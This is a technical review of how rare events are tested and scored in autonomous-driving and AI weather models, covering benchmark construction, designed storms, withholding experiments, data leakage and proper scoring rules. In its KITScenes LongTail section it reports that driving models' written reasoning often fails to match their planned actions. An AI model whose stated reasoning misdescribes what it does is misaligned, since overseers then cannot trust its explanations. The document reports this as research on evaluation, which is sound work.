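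The ranking changes with the kind of event. In Sun, Li and colleagues' comparison of ten systems, GGDriver led overall, but NTR scored highest on construction zones (8.949) and DriveMA on cyclists (7.893). All ten did worse with cyclists than with construction zones. These categories are still broad. "Construction" includes detours, damaged road surfaces and people in uniform directing traffic, so a high score there does not show that a system obeys hand signals.

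### KITScenes LongTail: what models state and what they do

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested whether the reasoning that driving models write out matches their driving. Such reasoning seems to offer testers extra evidence, such as whether a model noticed a closed lane. The team built KITScenes LongTail from 1,000 nine-second scenarios that they recorded over two years in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. The scenarios include accidents, road closures, construction zones, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 kilometres per hour.

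Their standard of rarity is looser than Waymo's. They include night driving because about 88 percent of the scenes in nuScenes take place by day, even though driving at night is common. The set also contains some ordinary junctions, to test whether models follow instructions.

For each scenario, a program extracted four actions from the model's written reasoning, steering and acceleration in each of two time periods, and compared them with the path the model planned. For example, a model might write that it will slow down and move left around a closure, then plan to go straight on at the same speed. Across ten models, at least one of the four actions failed to match in 50 to 97 percent of scenarios. Requiring all four to match is strict, and the average share of individual actions that matched ranged from 50 to 77 percent.

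Wagner and colleagues then converted the written actions into paths with a simple model of how a car moves. This improved the average driving score for eight of the ten models. When the AutoVLA model's written and planned actions led to different scores, the written ones scored higher 86 percent of the time. The two exceptions, both versions of Alpamayo, drove best in the study, and their planned paths were usually better than their written reasoning. When the researchers made these two models' reasoning increasingly random until it was nonsense, the plans remained largely sensible.

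A correct explanation is therefore weak evidence that a car will respond correctly, and a wrong one does not prove the car will fail. But the reasoning has some influence. Seo and Joa tested Alpamayo 1.5 in 300 simulated scenes, where it passed 243 without its written reasoning, 252 with it and 262 with their controller. For a rare-event test, it is safest to score what the car does and use the explanation only as a clue to why it failed.

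### What a search of recordings misses

Waymo's rules can only find what its labelling software has recognised. If the software mistakes a mounted police officer for something else, the rule for uniformed pedestrians will not select the scene. The search is likely to miss some of the most useful cases, because anything that confuses the labelling software may also confuse a self-driving car. Human reviewers cannot recover them, because they see only what the rules have selected.

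To find out how much the rules miss, reviewers would have to watch driving that the rules had rejected. If the rules miss as many suitable miles as they find, about one in 3,100 rejected miles would be suitable. Reviewers would then have to watch around 31,000 miles to find ten suitable ones, which would take roughly 1,000 hours at an average speed of 30 miles per hour.

Other events are absent because they never happened near a recording car. An event that occurs once in 100 million miles has a 94 percent chance of not appearing in 6.39 million miles of logs. A company's precautions can also keep rare events out of its logs. If it takes its cars off the road before a storm, as Waymo did in November 2026, it will record few flooded streets.

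Even a good recording shows only what followed from the driver's actual choice. If the driver braked, the recording doesn't show how a pedestrian would have reacted had the car kept going, so testing that alternative requires simulation.

### Gray Swan Factory: working backwards to a storm

Weather researchers can look for unrecorded storms by running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions, but most runs produce nothing extreme. Hakim and Agrawal instead specified the storm they wanted and searched for starting conditions that would lead to it. They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines equations for the atmosphere's motion with a correction learned from data. Software can calculate how a small change to any of the model's starting values would alter the forecast.

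For Hurricane Fiona, the procedure was as follows:

1. Take the estimated state of the atmosphere at the start of September 22, 2022.
2. Run the model 48 hours ahead.
3. Calculate a "loss", a number that is lower the closer the forecast comes to the desired storm.
4. Adjust the starting values slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and return to step 2.

This is gradient descent, the method that developers also use to train machine-learning models. Hakim and Agrawal repeated the cycle 1,000 times. In simplified form, their loss was:

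loss = (forecast − target)² + 10,000 × (change to starting state)² + 100 × (change in first hour)²

The first term compares the forecast with a target of very low pressure near where Hurricane Sandy came ashore. The second keeps the starting state close to the real one, and the third suppresses artificial disturbances that would die away within an hour or so. The last two are averages over the model's grid.

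In about the first 200 cycles, the storm's final position moved from Nova Scotia to the US coast. The later cycles strengthened the storm, lowering its central pressure to 919 hectopascals, compared with 976 in the unaltered forecast and 940 for Sandy. The most important changes were to a trough, a southward dip in the jet stream, which shifted slightly west and merged with the hurricane. Changing only the hurricane's immediate surroundings barely altered the outcome, while changing only the conditions elsewhere produced a storm of 954 hectopascals. The method also turned four other Atlantic hurricanes into storms with lower central pressures than Sandy's.

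The researchers' settings partly determine how extreme the result is. When they made the penalty on changes to the starting state five times larger, the altered Fiona only matched Sandy's pressure, and without the penalty it reached 896 hectopascals. They also changed the starting temperatures at random 1,000 times, by similar amounts, and none of these changes led to anything like the designed storm. The method can find events that random sampling would almost certainly miss, but it doesn't estimate their probability.

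A designed storm is useful for planning and for studying how such storms form, but it is harder to use for scoring a forecast. Meteorologists know what the real Fiona did, but the only "outcome" of the altered one is NeuralGCM's own forecast. If a second model starts from the same conditions and predicts a weaker storm, researchers can't tell from the test which model is wrong.

### OpenLongTail: adding cameras to real events

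Many rare road events are recorded only on dashcams, which film the view ahead, but many driving models need video from several synchronised cameras. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the real footage of the event in front of the car and adds the missing views. The system estimates the car's motion and the distance to visible objects, then uses these estimates to place parts of the front image in the other views. For the rear views, it uses earlier frames, which show things the car has since passed. A video-generating model then generates the rest, using the views it has already made to keep the new ones consistent.

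Liu and colleagues mainly want these videos for training, and they tested the benefit of that training in a closed loop. In an open-loop test such as WOD-E2E, a system submits one plan and no car carries it out. In a closed loop, the plan moves a simulated car, the simulator draws what its cameras would now see, and the system plans again, so small errors can build up. The researchers tested Alpamayo R1, an earlier relative of the model that Seo and Joa used. They ran each of 53 rare events twice in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real drives.

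| Additional training | Average score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random clips | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Random clips and rare events from real cameras | 0.764 | 0% |
| Random clips and rare events with generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| The same, plus Waymo scenes with generated side views | 0.748 | 5.6% |

Ordinary random clips account for about 85 percent of the rise from 0.534 to 0.748 that Liu and colleagues emphasise, so the fairer comparison is between 0.716, the result with those clips, and 0.748. The fall in collisions from 11.1 percent to zero rests on little evidence, since the published percentages would fit two collisions in 18 cases, both at complex junctions. The results do support the claim that generated side views were nearly as useful as real ones.

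Adding Waymo's rare-event scenes raised the scores for cyclists, unusual vehicles and work zones, but lowered the score for complex junctions from 0.747 to 0.699. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to a mismatch in the data, because Waymo's scenes contain few junctions where people or cones guide the traffic, while the other rare-event data contained many.

### Waymo's world model

Waymo (2026) generates events that its cars have never recorded. In February it announced the Waymo World Model, built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant on the road and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Genie 3 learned from a very large collection of videos, so it can draw on events outside Waymo's logs.

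Engineers can change what the car does in the simulation, for instance to see whether it could safely have gone ahead where it actually gave way. They can move other road users, alter the road layout or change the traffic lights. They can also make changes, such as adding fog or snow, by describing them in words. The model can also turn dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed. Waymo considers this its most realistic option because it starts from something that happened.

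Waymo's model generates camera images and lidar data, which records distances measured with laser pulses. Because Genie 3 learned from flat video, Waymo gave its model additional training to produce the lidar data. This data is especially hard to check for rare events, since there may be no real lidar recording of a tornado, for example, to compare it with. Waymo's announcement contains many demonstrations but no measurements of how closely the simulations match reality or whether cars make the same mistakes in both.

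### Checking that a generated event is plausible

One check is to compare the event with observations that do not come from the simulator. Hakim and Agrawal did this for the trough that strengthened their storm, where the temperature about 5.5 km up fell to −22 °C. Weather balloons from Wallops Island, Virginia, had never measured below −21 °C at that date and hour since 1963, but those from Sterling, Virginia, had once measured −23 °C two days earlier in the season. The trough was therefore near the edge of the observed record.

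Another check is to run the event in a different model. The search used a coarse grid, with points 2.8 degrees apart. Versions of NeuralGCM with finer grids produced a storm in almost the same place, with pressures of 927 and 929 hectopascals instead of 919. This is encouraging, but the versions share a basic design, and none of them resolves a hurricane's core. For most of the two days, the coarse version gave the real Fiona a pressure of about 985 to 990 hectopascals, when it was actually 930 to 935. Hakim and Agrawal acknowledge that this flaw might explain why the jet stream seemed to matter more than the hurricane. A detailed conventional weather model would provide a stronger test.

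Researchers can test generated video by hiding a real recording and measuring how closely the system recreates it. On scenes outside its training data, OpenLongTail's typical pixel error was roughly 22 to 26 percent of the full brightness range, only a little better than rival methods. Its views agreed with one another much better than its rivals' views did, scoring 82 on a scale where 100 is ideal, while no rival scored above 19. But views can agree and still be inaccurate, for example if they all omit a car that was in the real scene.

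People can also judge realism, ideally without knowing which videos are real. *RoboCoach* (2026) evaluated a robot simulator this way. Two people rated how well each video obeyed physics, without being told that real videos were mixed in, and they gave the real ones full marks. The researchers had first tried an automatic judge, but dropped it after it rated some generated videos above the real ones. Real recordings are an easy way to test any automatic judge before relying on it.

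A simulated world must respond correctly to what the car or robot does, as well as look convincing. In a driving test, if braking doesn't slow the simulated car, a correct response could end in a crash. *WorldOlympiad 2.0* (2026), a test of robot simulators, found that high visual scores often accompanied large errors in movement. *StrideWorld* (2026) tests whether a generated scene keeps its shape and whether the camera moves as commanded. Its scores would rank a video that human raters had accepted above one they had rejected 88 percent of the time, compared with 53 to 71 percent for other measures.

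The most relevant check for a benchmark is whether the system under test behaves the same way in simulation as on the road. Engineers can recreate recorded events, run the same software in them and compare its mistakes with those made on the road. Xu and colleagues suggest that their real scenes could help to test simulators. Matching behaviour on those scenes would still be only indirect evidence of how the system would behave in a tornado, because nobody has recorded a Waymo car encountering one.

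### Why simulators share their makers' blind spots

A simulator produces a rare event only if someone asks for it, and an engineer who has never thought of an officer on horseback will not prompt for one. Hakim and Agrawal's search relies less on human foresight because it found the changes to the jet stream automatically, but they still chose the place, the type of disaster and the limits on the starting state. The search would not have revealed a dangerous heatwave somewhere else.

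The details of a simulated event also depend on what its makers know. If they assume that a traffic officer always faces the driver and uses standard signals, a car could pass thousands of simulated encounters and still fail when an officer turns away to talk to a colleague. More runs would make the result look more certain without testing the assumption. In a learned simulator, the assumption can come from the training videos without anyone having made it deliberately.

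The problem is worse if the simulator and the system under test were trained on the same data. If the data doesn't show how deep water hides a kerb, the simulator may render a kerb that is plainly visible, and the car will avoid it. Test builders can reduce this overlap by using recordings from other companies, accident reports and simulators with a different design. They can also ask people who deal with the event, such as traffic police, what is missing from the simulated scenes.

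## Withholding extreme events from training

Researchers can delete every example of a known kind of extreme event from the training data, train a model on the rest, and test it on real events of the deleted kind. These events are new to the model but, unlike designed storms, have recorded outcomes to compare its forecasts with.

The method can also show why a model fails. A model might forecast a Category 5 hurricane poorly because its training data lacked similar storms, because the model is weak, or because no model could have forecast that storm well. If researchers train one version with strong storms and another without them, and only the second fails, the missing storms are the likely cause.

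*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* describes an early example from 2019. Scher and Messori trained neural networks on Lorenz-63, a small set of equations with chaotic solutions. A network trained on the full range of the system's behaviour reproduced it almost perfectly, but when they left part of that range out of the training data, the network did very poorly on the missing part.

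### The hurricane experiment

Sun and colleagues' 2025 hurricane study used FourCastNet, an NVIDIA model that forecasts the global atmosphere in six-hour steps. It learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Each training sample is a snapshot of the whole globe, so removing a typhoon near Japan also removes the weather in Europe at that moment.

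The researchers made five training sets from 1979–2015 data. They identified strong storms by their air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger storms.

| Training set | Snapshots removed |
|---|---|
| Full | None |
| No strong storms | All with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics, a quarter of the total |
| Random removal | The same number, chosen at random from those without a strong storm |
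| No strong Pacific storms | Those with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical western Pacific |
| No strong Atlantic storms | Those with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

The random-removal set shows whether having less training data is enough to make the model worse. Deleting hurricanes removes more of the hurricane season than of the rest of the year, so the random-removal set has the same mix of seasons as the set without strong storms.

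Training starts from random internal numbers, and a different start can produce a somewhat different model. Sun and colleagues therefore trained five models on each set, 25 in total. They tested the models on 20 storms from 2018–2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, which they treated as Category 5. For each storm, they ran each model from 51 slightly different estimates of the starting weather, giving 5,100 forecasts (5 × 51 × 20) for each of the first three training sets. They then repeated the test from a later starting point, when the storms were already strong.

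The models trained without strong storms failed to forecast the strengthening of Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 140 kilometres per hour in a single day in 2023. All their forecasts showed Lee weakening at first, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. In nearly all the forecasts from the models trained on the full data or with random data removed, the pressure fell below 970 hPa, although about a day late.

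The other storms followed the same pattern. When the forecasts began a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, the models trained without strong storms did reasonably well for about a day. After that, the predicted storm strengthened much more slowly, and its pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. These models predicted that the storm would weaken when the forecasts began a day after it had passed 988 hPa. A few forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

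The random-removal models performed about as well as the full ones, so losing a quarter of the data does not explain the failure. Both groups still tended to underestimate the storms, even with examples in their training data.

Ordinary tests would not have exposed the problem. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Information*, compare the first three groups of models on large-scale weather from 24 starting dates in 2018 and find similar accuracy, both globally and in the tropics. The groups also did about equally well on Category 1 and 2 storms, and even on the paths of the Category 5 storms, because a hurricane's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare. A forecaster using the models trained without strong storms would have had roughly the right location but a badly wrong strength, and would have seen no sign of the error in the forecast.

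### Why mid-latitude storms did not help

The training set without strong storms still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, because the researchers had removed them only from the tropics. Winter storms over the North Atlantic, for example, often reach such pressures. These mid-latitude storms did not help the models forecast hurricanes, because they get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, whereas hurricanes get theirs from water vapour condensing in rising air and have their strongest winds near the centre.

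In the tropics, winds become much stronger as pressure falls below about 1,000 hPa. In the middle latitudes, the link is much looser, and low pressure often occurs with weak winds. The training data therefore included examples of very low pressure, but not of how pressure, wind and moisture change together in a strong hurricane.

Sun and colleagues also considered whether the failing models had simply not learned the physics of hurricanes. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds around a hurricane approximately satisfy this equation:

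g × (change in Z per metre outward) = V² ÷ r + f × V

*Z* is the height at which the air has a given pressure, *r* the distance from the centre, *V* the wind speed, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, and *f* a number that depends on latitude. The left side represents the inward pull of low pressure, and the right side the outward effects of the air's curved path and the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the full models' forecasts broke this balance about as badly as those of the models trained without strong storms, so the imbalance cannot explain why only one group failed.

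Training on strong storms from another ocean did help. The models trained without strong storms in one basin correctly forecast that every test storm there would intensify, and for many storms the pressure fell well below 970 hPa. On three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the models trained without strong Pacific storms did about as well as the full models. This transfer was not guaranteed, because the inputs indirectly reveal location and the models could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

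The evidence is stronger for the Pacific than for the Atlantic, which had only four test storms. Sun and colleagues suggest that the one-basin models did worse than the full ones because they had fewer strong storms to learn from. That explanation is plausible for the Pacific, which accounted for about half of the strong-storm snapshots, but less convincing for the Atlantic, which accounted for only about 9 percent.

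### Dubai: extrapolation or translocation

In their study of Dubai's 2024 rainfall, Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways a model might forecast an event stronger than any in the local record. Extrapolation means learning from weaker events in the same place, and translocation means learning from similar events elsewhere that were at least as strong. In the hurricane experiment, extrapolation failed and translocation partly worked.

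AIFS, the European weather centre's AI model, forecast the Dubai rain about as well as GraphCast did. During the storm, the southerly wind and the humidity together carried more moisture north than in any local training example, although neither was unprecedented near Dubai on its own.

To test for translocation, the researchers fine-tuned GraphCast, giving the existing model a shorter round of extra training instead of retraining it from scratch. They used data from 2008–2017, capping rainfall in similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 millimetres per 12 hours and leaving Dubai's data unchanged. They reasoned that the cap should make no difference if GraphCast had extrapolated from weaker storms around Dubai.

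GraphCast's five-day forecast for Dubai fell from more than 50 millimetres of rain to slightly above 30. The model still predicted the wind and pressure pattern correctly, and its accuracy in 72 test forecasts from across 2024 hardly changed. This is good evidence that what GraphCast learns about rain in one region affects its forecasts in another.

The capping experiment is weaker evidence that GraphCast could not have extrapolated. The altered data still contain the heavy storms, but with their rainfall limited to 30 millimetres, so GraphCast may have learned this artificial ceiling and applied it to Dubai. Deleting the storms would have removed the examples of heavy rain without adding false ones. The researchers also compared the fine-tuned model with the original GraphCast, so a version fine-tuned on the same years without the cap would have been a useful control.

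A model can underestimate an extreme even when its training data contain stronger ones. Sun and colleagues also examined five mid-latitude storms that each brought 90 to 100 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts reached only 30 to 60 millimetres, although its training data included a similar storm with 126. The researchers attribute part of the shortfall to smoothing, since these models reproduce broad weather patterns better than small, intense areas of rain. FuXi's forecasts for Dubai support this explanation, peaking at about 25 millimetres five days ahead but 44 one day ahead, so the local maximum of 33 was not a fixed limit for the model. A withholding test therefore needs a version of the model trained with the extremes, because researchers could otherwise mistake smoothing for a failure to extrapolate.

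### How far the hurricane result reaches

FourCastNet is an older model, which Sun and colleagues chose partly because it took relatively little compute to train. It is also deterministic, meaning it produces a single forecast from a given starting state. *Beyond the record* points out that a model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which makes extremes look milder. This tendency cannot explain the main result of the hurricane experiment, because the full models shared it and still forecast very strong storms. But the result may not apply to newer models that generate a range of possible outcomes.

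Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about one such model in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*. They trained the model, StormGen, on rainfall in southeast Texas but withheld 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey in 2017. They then gave StormGen the first hours of each withheld storm and had it generate 32 possible continuations. For a typical storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak, and this share did not fall systematically for more severe storms.

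StormGen's task was easier than FourCastNet's in one important way, because Tsao and colleagues told StormGen to produce an extreme storm, while FourCastNet had to predict from the state of the atmosphere that a storm would become extreme. StormGen can therefore provide scenarios for flood planners, but the experiment does not show that it could warn them of a coming storm. The model also tends to make storms too wet. For two watersheds near Houston, its median rainfall for 24 hours of Harvey was 268 millimetres, compared with 168 in the reference data.

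The hurricane experiment also required a large extrapolation. A quarter of all snapshots had a pressure below 988 hPa somewhere in the tropics, so the researchers withheld a fairly common condition from training and then tested the models on storms below 970 hPa. A weather service would more often need to know whether a model trained on every recorded hurricane could forecast one slightly stronger than the record. The experiment gives reason to doubt that it could, but does not test this smaller extrapolation. Removing only the strongest storms from training, then progressively weaker ones too, would show how quickly performance declines.

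The pressure threshold only roughly approximates storm category, which officially depends on wind speed. The median pressure of Category 3 storms in ERA5 is 987 hPa, almost exactly at the cut-off, so many Category 3 readings fall on each side of it. The test years also had more than 20 real Category 5 storms, but ERA5 shows some of them as too weak to qualify. One of the 20 test storms, from March 2018, is an error in ERA5, not a real storm.

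These problems matter more for the labels than for the comparison between models, because the researchers used the same pressure data for training and testing. But a model could match the ERA5 rainfall peak and still give little idea of the worst local flooding. That peak of 60 millimetres covers 12 hours and is averaged over a large square. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, report that Dubai Airport received 144 millimetres in 24 hours and that the highest total in the country was 259.5 millimetres.

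The computing required limits how often researchers can repeat such experiments. Each FourCastNet model took about seven days to train on four A100 chips, so all 25 needed around 700 chip-days. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain in *SIAM News* that such controlled experiments are uncommon because developers usually devote their computing resources to improving forecasts. Heatwaves, cold spells and other extremes would each need their own experiment, since models may learn some of them from weaker examples more easily than they learn hurricanes.

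Researchers can extend this test by adding a few extreme events back to the training data and measuring how many the model needs. According to Smart Cities Dive (2026), the team found that as few as five simulated extremes can substantially improve an AI model's predictions of such events. The announcement includes no data, so the size of the improvement and the events tested are unclear.

### Splitting the data by date

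An easier way to obtain unseen events is to test a model on events that occurred after its training data ends. This requires no retraining and resembles real use, where a model learns from the past and forecasts the future. It can also provide many cases. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* recounts that, for 2020 alone, Zhang and colleagues found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records at individual points on land. The number of separate weather events is much smaller, because one heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points.

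Splitting the data by date does not guarantee that a test event is of a kind the model has never seen, because the model may have learned from similar weather elsewhere, as with the Dubai rain. Later comparisons of AI and physics-based forecasts on such records have also produced conflicting results about which does better.

Climate change also makes a model's errors on recent extremes harder to interpret. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) finds that AI weather and climate models tend to predict temperatures that are too low for recent years, because most of their training data come from a cooler period. For two of the models, FourCastNet and Pangu, the error was almost entirely in the hottest predictions. If a model underestimates a heatwave in 2023, the cause could be the rarity of the event, the warmer climate or both. Controlled withholding largely avoids this problem,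 because the versions being compared are trained on the same range of years.

Date splits also become unfair when models have different training periods. *Beyond the record* tests four AI systems on records set in 2022. GenCast-mini's training data end in 2018, while those of Google's WeatherNext 2 end in 2021. Suppose a town's July record was 38 °C until 2020, rose to 40 °C that year, and rose again to 41 °C in 2022. The 2022 record is one degree above the town's July high in WeatherNext 2's training data, but three degrees above the one in GenCast-mini's.

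As developers add newer data, old test events become training examples. Of the 20 storms in the hurricane experiment, 16 occurred before the end of 2021, so WeatherNext 2's training period includes them. Only Nanmadol (2022) and Khanun, Lee and Mawar (2023) fall outside it. The 20 storms occurred over six years, so a replacement test set of the same size would take about as long to collect. This is a serious problem for rare events, because testers cannot gather a fresh sample for each new model.

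### Models trained on web data

Sun and colleagues could remove strong hurricanes with one rule about air pressure, but no such rule exists for a model trained on large parts of the web. To withhold city-wide blackouts, for example, developers would have to find references to them in news reports, engineering manuals, novels, videos and translations. A search for the word "blackout" would miss an article about a city that "lost power" and remove articles about people fainting.

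A stricter filter that deleted every text about electricity failures would also remove much of what the model could learn about power grids, hospitals and emergency services, so a poor result might reflect the loss of that background knowledge. The random-removal control would not solve this, since randomly chosen documents would mostly concern other subjects. The control would instead need to remove a comparable amount of text about power grids that did not mention blackouts. Developers would also have to train a large model at least twice, which would cost far more than training FourCastNet.

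Systems trained on company data can have the same problem if they build on web-trained models. A tornado may be absent from Waymo's driving logs but present in the videos that Genie 3 was trained on.

A test can still be valid when the training data covered the kind of event being tested. If a driving model has learned from the web that police officers can override traffic lights, it will also have that knowledge on the road, so the test should let the model use it. The result is misleading if the training data contained the test cases or their correct answers, because the model may then do well on those cases and fail on new ones. For a forecasting question, a news report of the outcome contains the answer. A model trained on text from May 2024 could "forecast" the April 2024 Dubai flood by repeating the reports.

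Published rare-event tests have already been used to train automated-driving models. DriveMA and OpenLongTail, for example, trained models on scenes that Waymo had published. This broke no rules, but those scenes can no longer serve as an unseen test for the resulting models or for later models built on those models.

Both teams disclosed what they had done. When a developer does not publish its training data, outsiders may be unable to tell whether test cases have leaked into it. They can compare a model's results on published cases with its results on new cases of the same kind. Much worse results on the new cases would suggest that the published ones had leaked. But the new cases must be equally difficult, and for rare events there may be too few to distinguish a leak from chance.

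Keeping the test private protects it better, although each score a team receives still reveals some information about it. After a model's training has ended, test builders can also write new variations, such as an officer directing traffic with a torch or from horseback. The training data would not contain exact copies of these, but the model may still have learned from similar cases. The closest equivalent to the hurricane experiment would use a smaller model trained from scratch on data that researchers can search in full. They would then have to show separately that the result also holds for larger models.

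## Scoring models on rare events

A test with well-chosen cases can still rank models in the wrong order if its scoring method is poor. When scores are averaged over all cases, the rare ones have little effect on the result. Scoring only the rare cases favours models that predict disaster too often. Weather forecasters have studied both problems in detail, and both were central to a 2026 dispute over whether AI models or physics-based ones are better at forecasting record weather.

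### Why averages hide the tail

Suppose model A's temperature forecasts are off by 2 °C on ordinary days and by 3 °C on days that break a record, while model B's are off by 1.9 °C and 8 °C. If one day in 1,000 breaks a record, the mean squared error is 4.0 for A and 3.7 for B. Model B gets the better score, although people relying on it might prepare for 35 °C on a day that reaches 43 °C.

Tropical cyclones have the same problem, because they cover only about 0.5 percent of the points in a global simulation. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI models, Google DeepMind's GenCast and NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3, on storms from 2021 to 2023. Over the whole globe, their scores differed by about 1 percent. In the regions around the storms, GenCast scored 3 to 5 percent better for forecasts one to nine days ahead. But even the regional score did not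 show that GenCast underestimated the storms' peak winds by more than FourCastNet 3 did for about the first six days.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring models only on the days when the extreme event happened rewards exaggerated forecasts. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes this problem in detail.

A small example uses the Brier score, a common measure for forecasts of whether something will happen:

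Brier score = (p − o)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 10 percent chance of happening each day. One forecaster says "10 percent" every day and another says "90 percent".

| Daily forecast | Score on event days | Score on other days | Average over all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
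| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The averages weight event days by 0.1 and other days by 0.9. The first forecaster is exactly right about the probability and scores much better overall, but scores far worse on event days. If only event days counted, forecasting 100 percent every day would earn a perfect score of 0. Forecasters who expect to be evaluated this way can therefore improve their scores by reporting higher probabilities than they believe.

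The problem also affects forecasts of quantities. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger random part. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part, and the "unconditional" forecaster knows only the long-run distribution. The "extremist" also knows the predictable part but always adds 2.5 to the forecast, which is two and a half times the outcomes' standard deviation.

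| Forecaster | Average error, all cases | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist forecaster scores worst of the three overall but best on extreme days. This reversal disappears when the random part of the outcome is small, because the perfect forecaster is then close to the truth even on extreme days. The dilemma is therefore worst for events that are hard to predict.

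In *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, Tichy (2023) explains the bias with a supermarket that forecasts each item's average daily sales. Any item that sold nothing today had too high a forecast, since no forecast of average sales can be below zero. Today's best-sellers include many items that had an unusually good day, so their forecasts tend to look too low. Neither pattern means that the forecasts were bad. Tichy recommends grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome. Items with a forecast of ten sales should sell ten on average, and an event should happen on about a tenth of the days when its forecast probability was 10 percent.

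The public usually groups forecasts by outcome. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter for not warning the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

A benchmark made up only of rare events can create the same incentive outside forecasting. If every scene in a driving test contains a closed lane, a car that treats any traffic cone as a closure will pass, even if it also stops for cones stacked on a parked truck. The test also needs similar scenes in which the lane is open. Waymo's Rater Feedback Score helps by deducting points for needless braking. However, it applies only to scenes that people selected for being unusual.

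### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. The Brier score is proper as long as every day counts. If a forecaster believes that the probability is *q* but states *p*, the expected score is:

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p² = (p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*. In the example above, *q* is 0.1, so the last term is 0.09. A forecast of 90 percent makes the first term 0.8², or 0.64, for a total of 0.73.

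For very rare events, even a proper score can make a useless forecast look good. If an event happens on one day in 1,000, a forecaster who always says "0 percent" gets an average Brier score of 0.001, while one who always says "0.1 percent" gets 0.000999. Researchers therefore often report a skill score, which compares a model with a reference forecast:

skill = 1 − (model's average score ÷ reference's average score)

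A skill of 0.2 means the model's score is 20 percent better than the reference's. Past frequencies are a common reference, but they are useless for record-breaking weather because they give it a probability of zero, since nothing in the past exceeded the record. *Beyond the record* uses a physics-based forecast as the reference instead. A model's skill can then rise only because the physics-based forecast got worse.

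The Brier score covers yes-or-no events. For a quantity such as temperature, researchers often use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

*F(z)* is the forecast probability that the temperature will be *z* or lower, and *y* is the actual temperature. The term 1(y ≤ z) equals 1 if *y* is at or below *z* and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is the Brier score for the event "*z* or lower", added up over every possible *z*. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the size of the error.

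To focus on extremes, the threshold-weighted CRPS adds up only the part above a threshold *t*:

twCRPS = ∫ from t to ∞ of [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

An equivalent method is to replace every forecast value and outcome below *t* with *t* and then calculate the ordinary CRPS. For cold extremes, researchers use the part below the threshold instead.

*Beyond the record* illustrates the two scores with a bell-shaped forecast centred on 41 °C, with a standard deviation of 1 °C, in a place where the record is 40 °C. For two possible outcomes, the scores work out as follows:

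| Actual temperature | CRPS | twCRPS above 40 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 43 °C | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 38 °C | 2.44 | 0.60 |

At 43 °C, nearly all the error lies above the record, so the scores are almost the same. At 38 °C, the record stands, but the forecast still gets a penalty of 0.60 for making a new record look likely. The penalty would be the same for any temperature up to 40 °C. Because ordinary days stay in the average, a forecaster can't improve the expected score by exaggerating.

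In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, the threshold-weighted score ranks the extremist clearly last, at 0.575. But it barely separates the perfect forecaster (0.018) from the unconditional one (0.019), so it is better at detecting exaggeration than skill. Weighting also did not generally make it easier to tell in statistical tests which of two forecasts was better. Weighting leaves out information from the rest of the distribution, which can help to distinguish them. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also cautions that evaluating rare events can take large samples even with a suitable score.

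### Tail calibration

Proper scoring rules also have a limit that more data can't remove. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that two forecasts can have almost the same expected score even when their tails differ enormously.

For example, a forecast that follows a standard bell curve gives a value above 10 a probability of less than 1 in 10²². Mixing in a second distribution, with a weight of one in a billion, that exceeds 10 once in every 100 draws raises that probability to 1 in 100 billion, more than a trillion times higher. The expected score hardly changes, because the mixture is almost identical to the original over the range where data will fall. A smaller weight would bring the scores even closer together, but the second distribution would still supply nearly all the probability of sufficiently extreme values.

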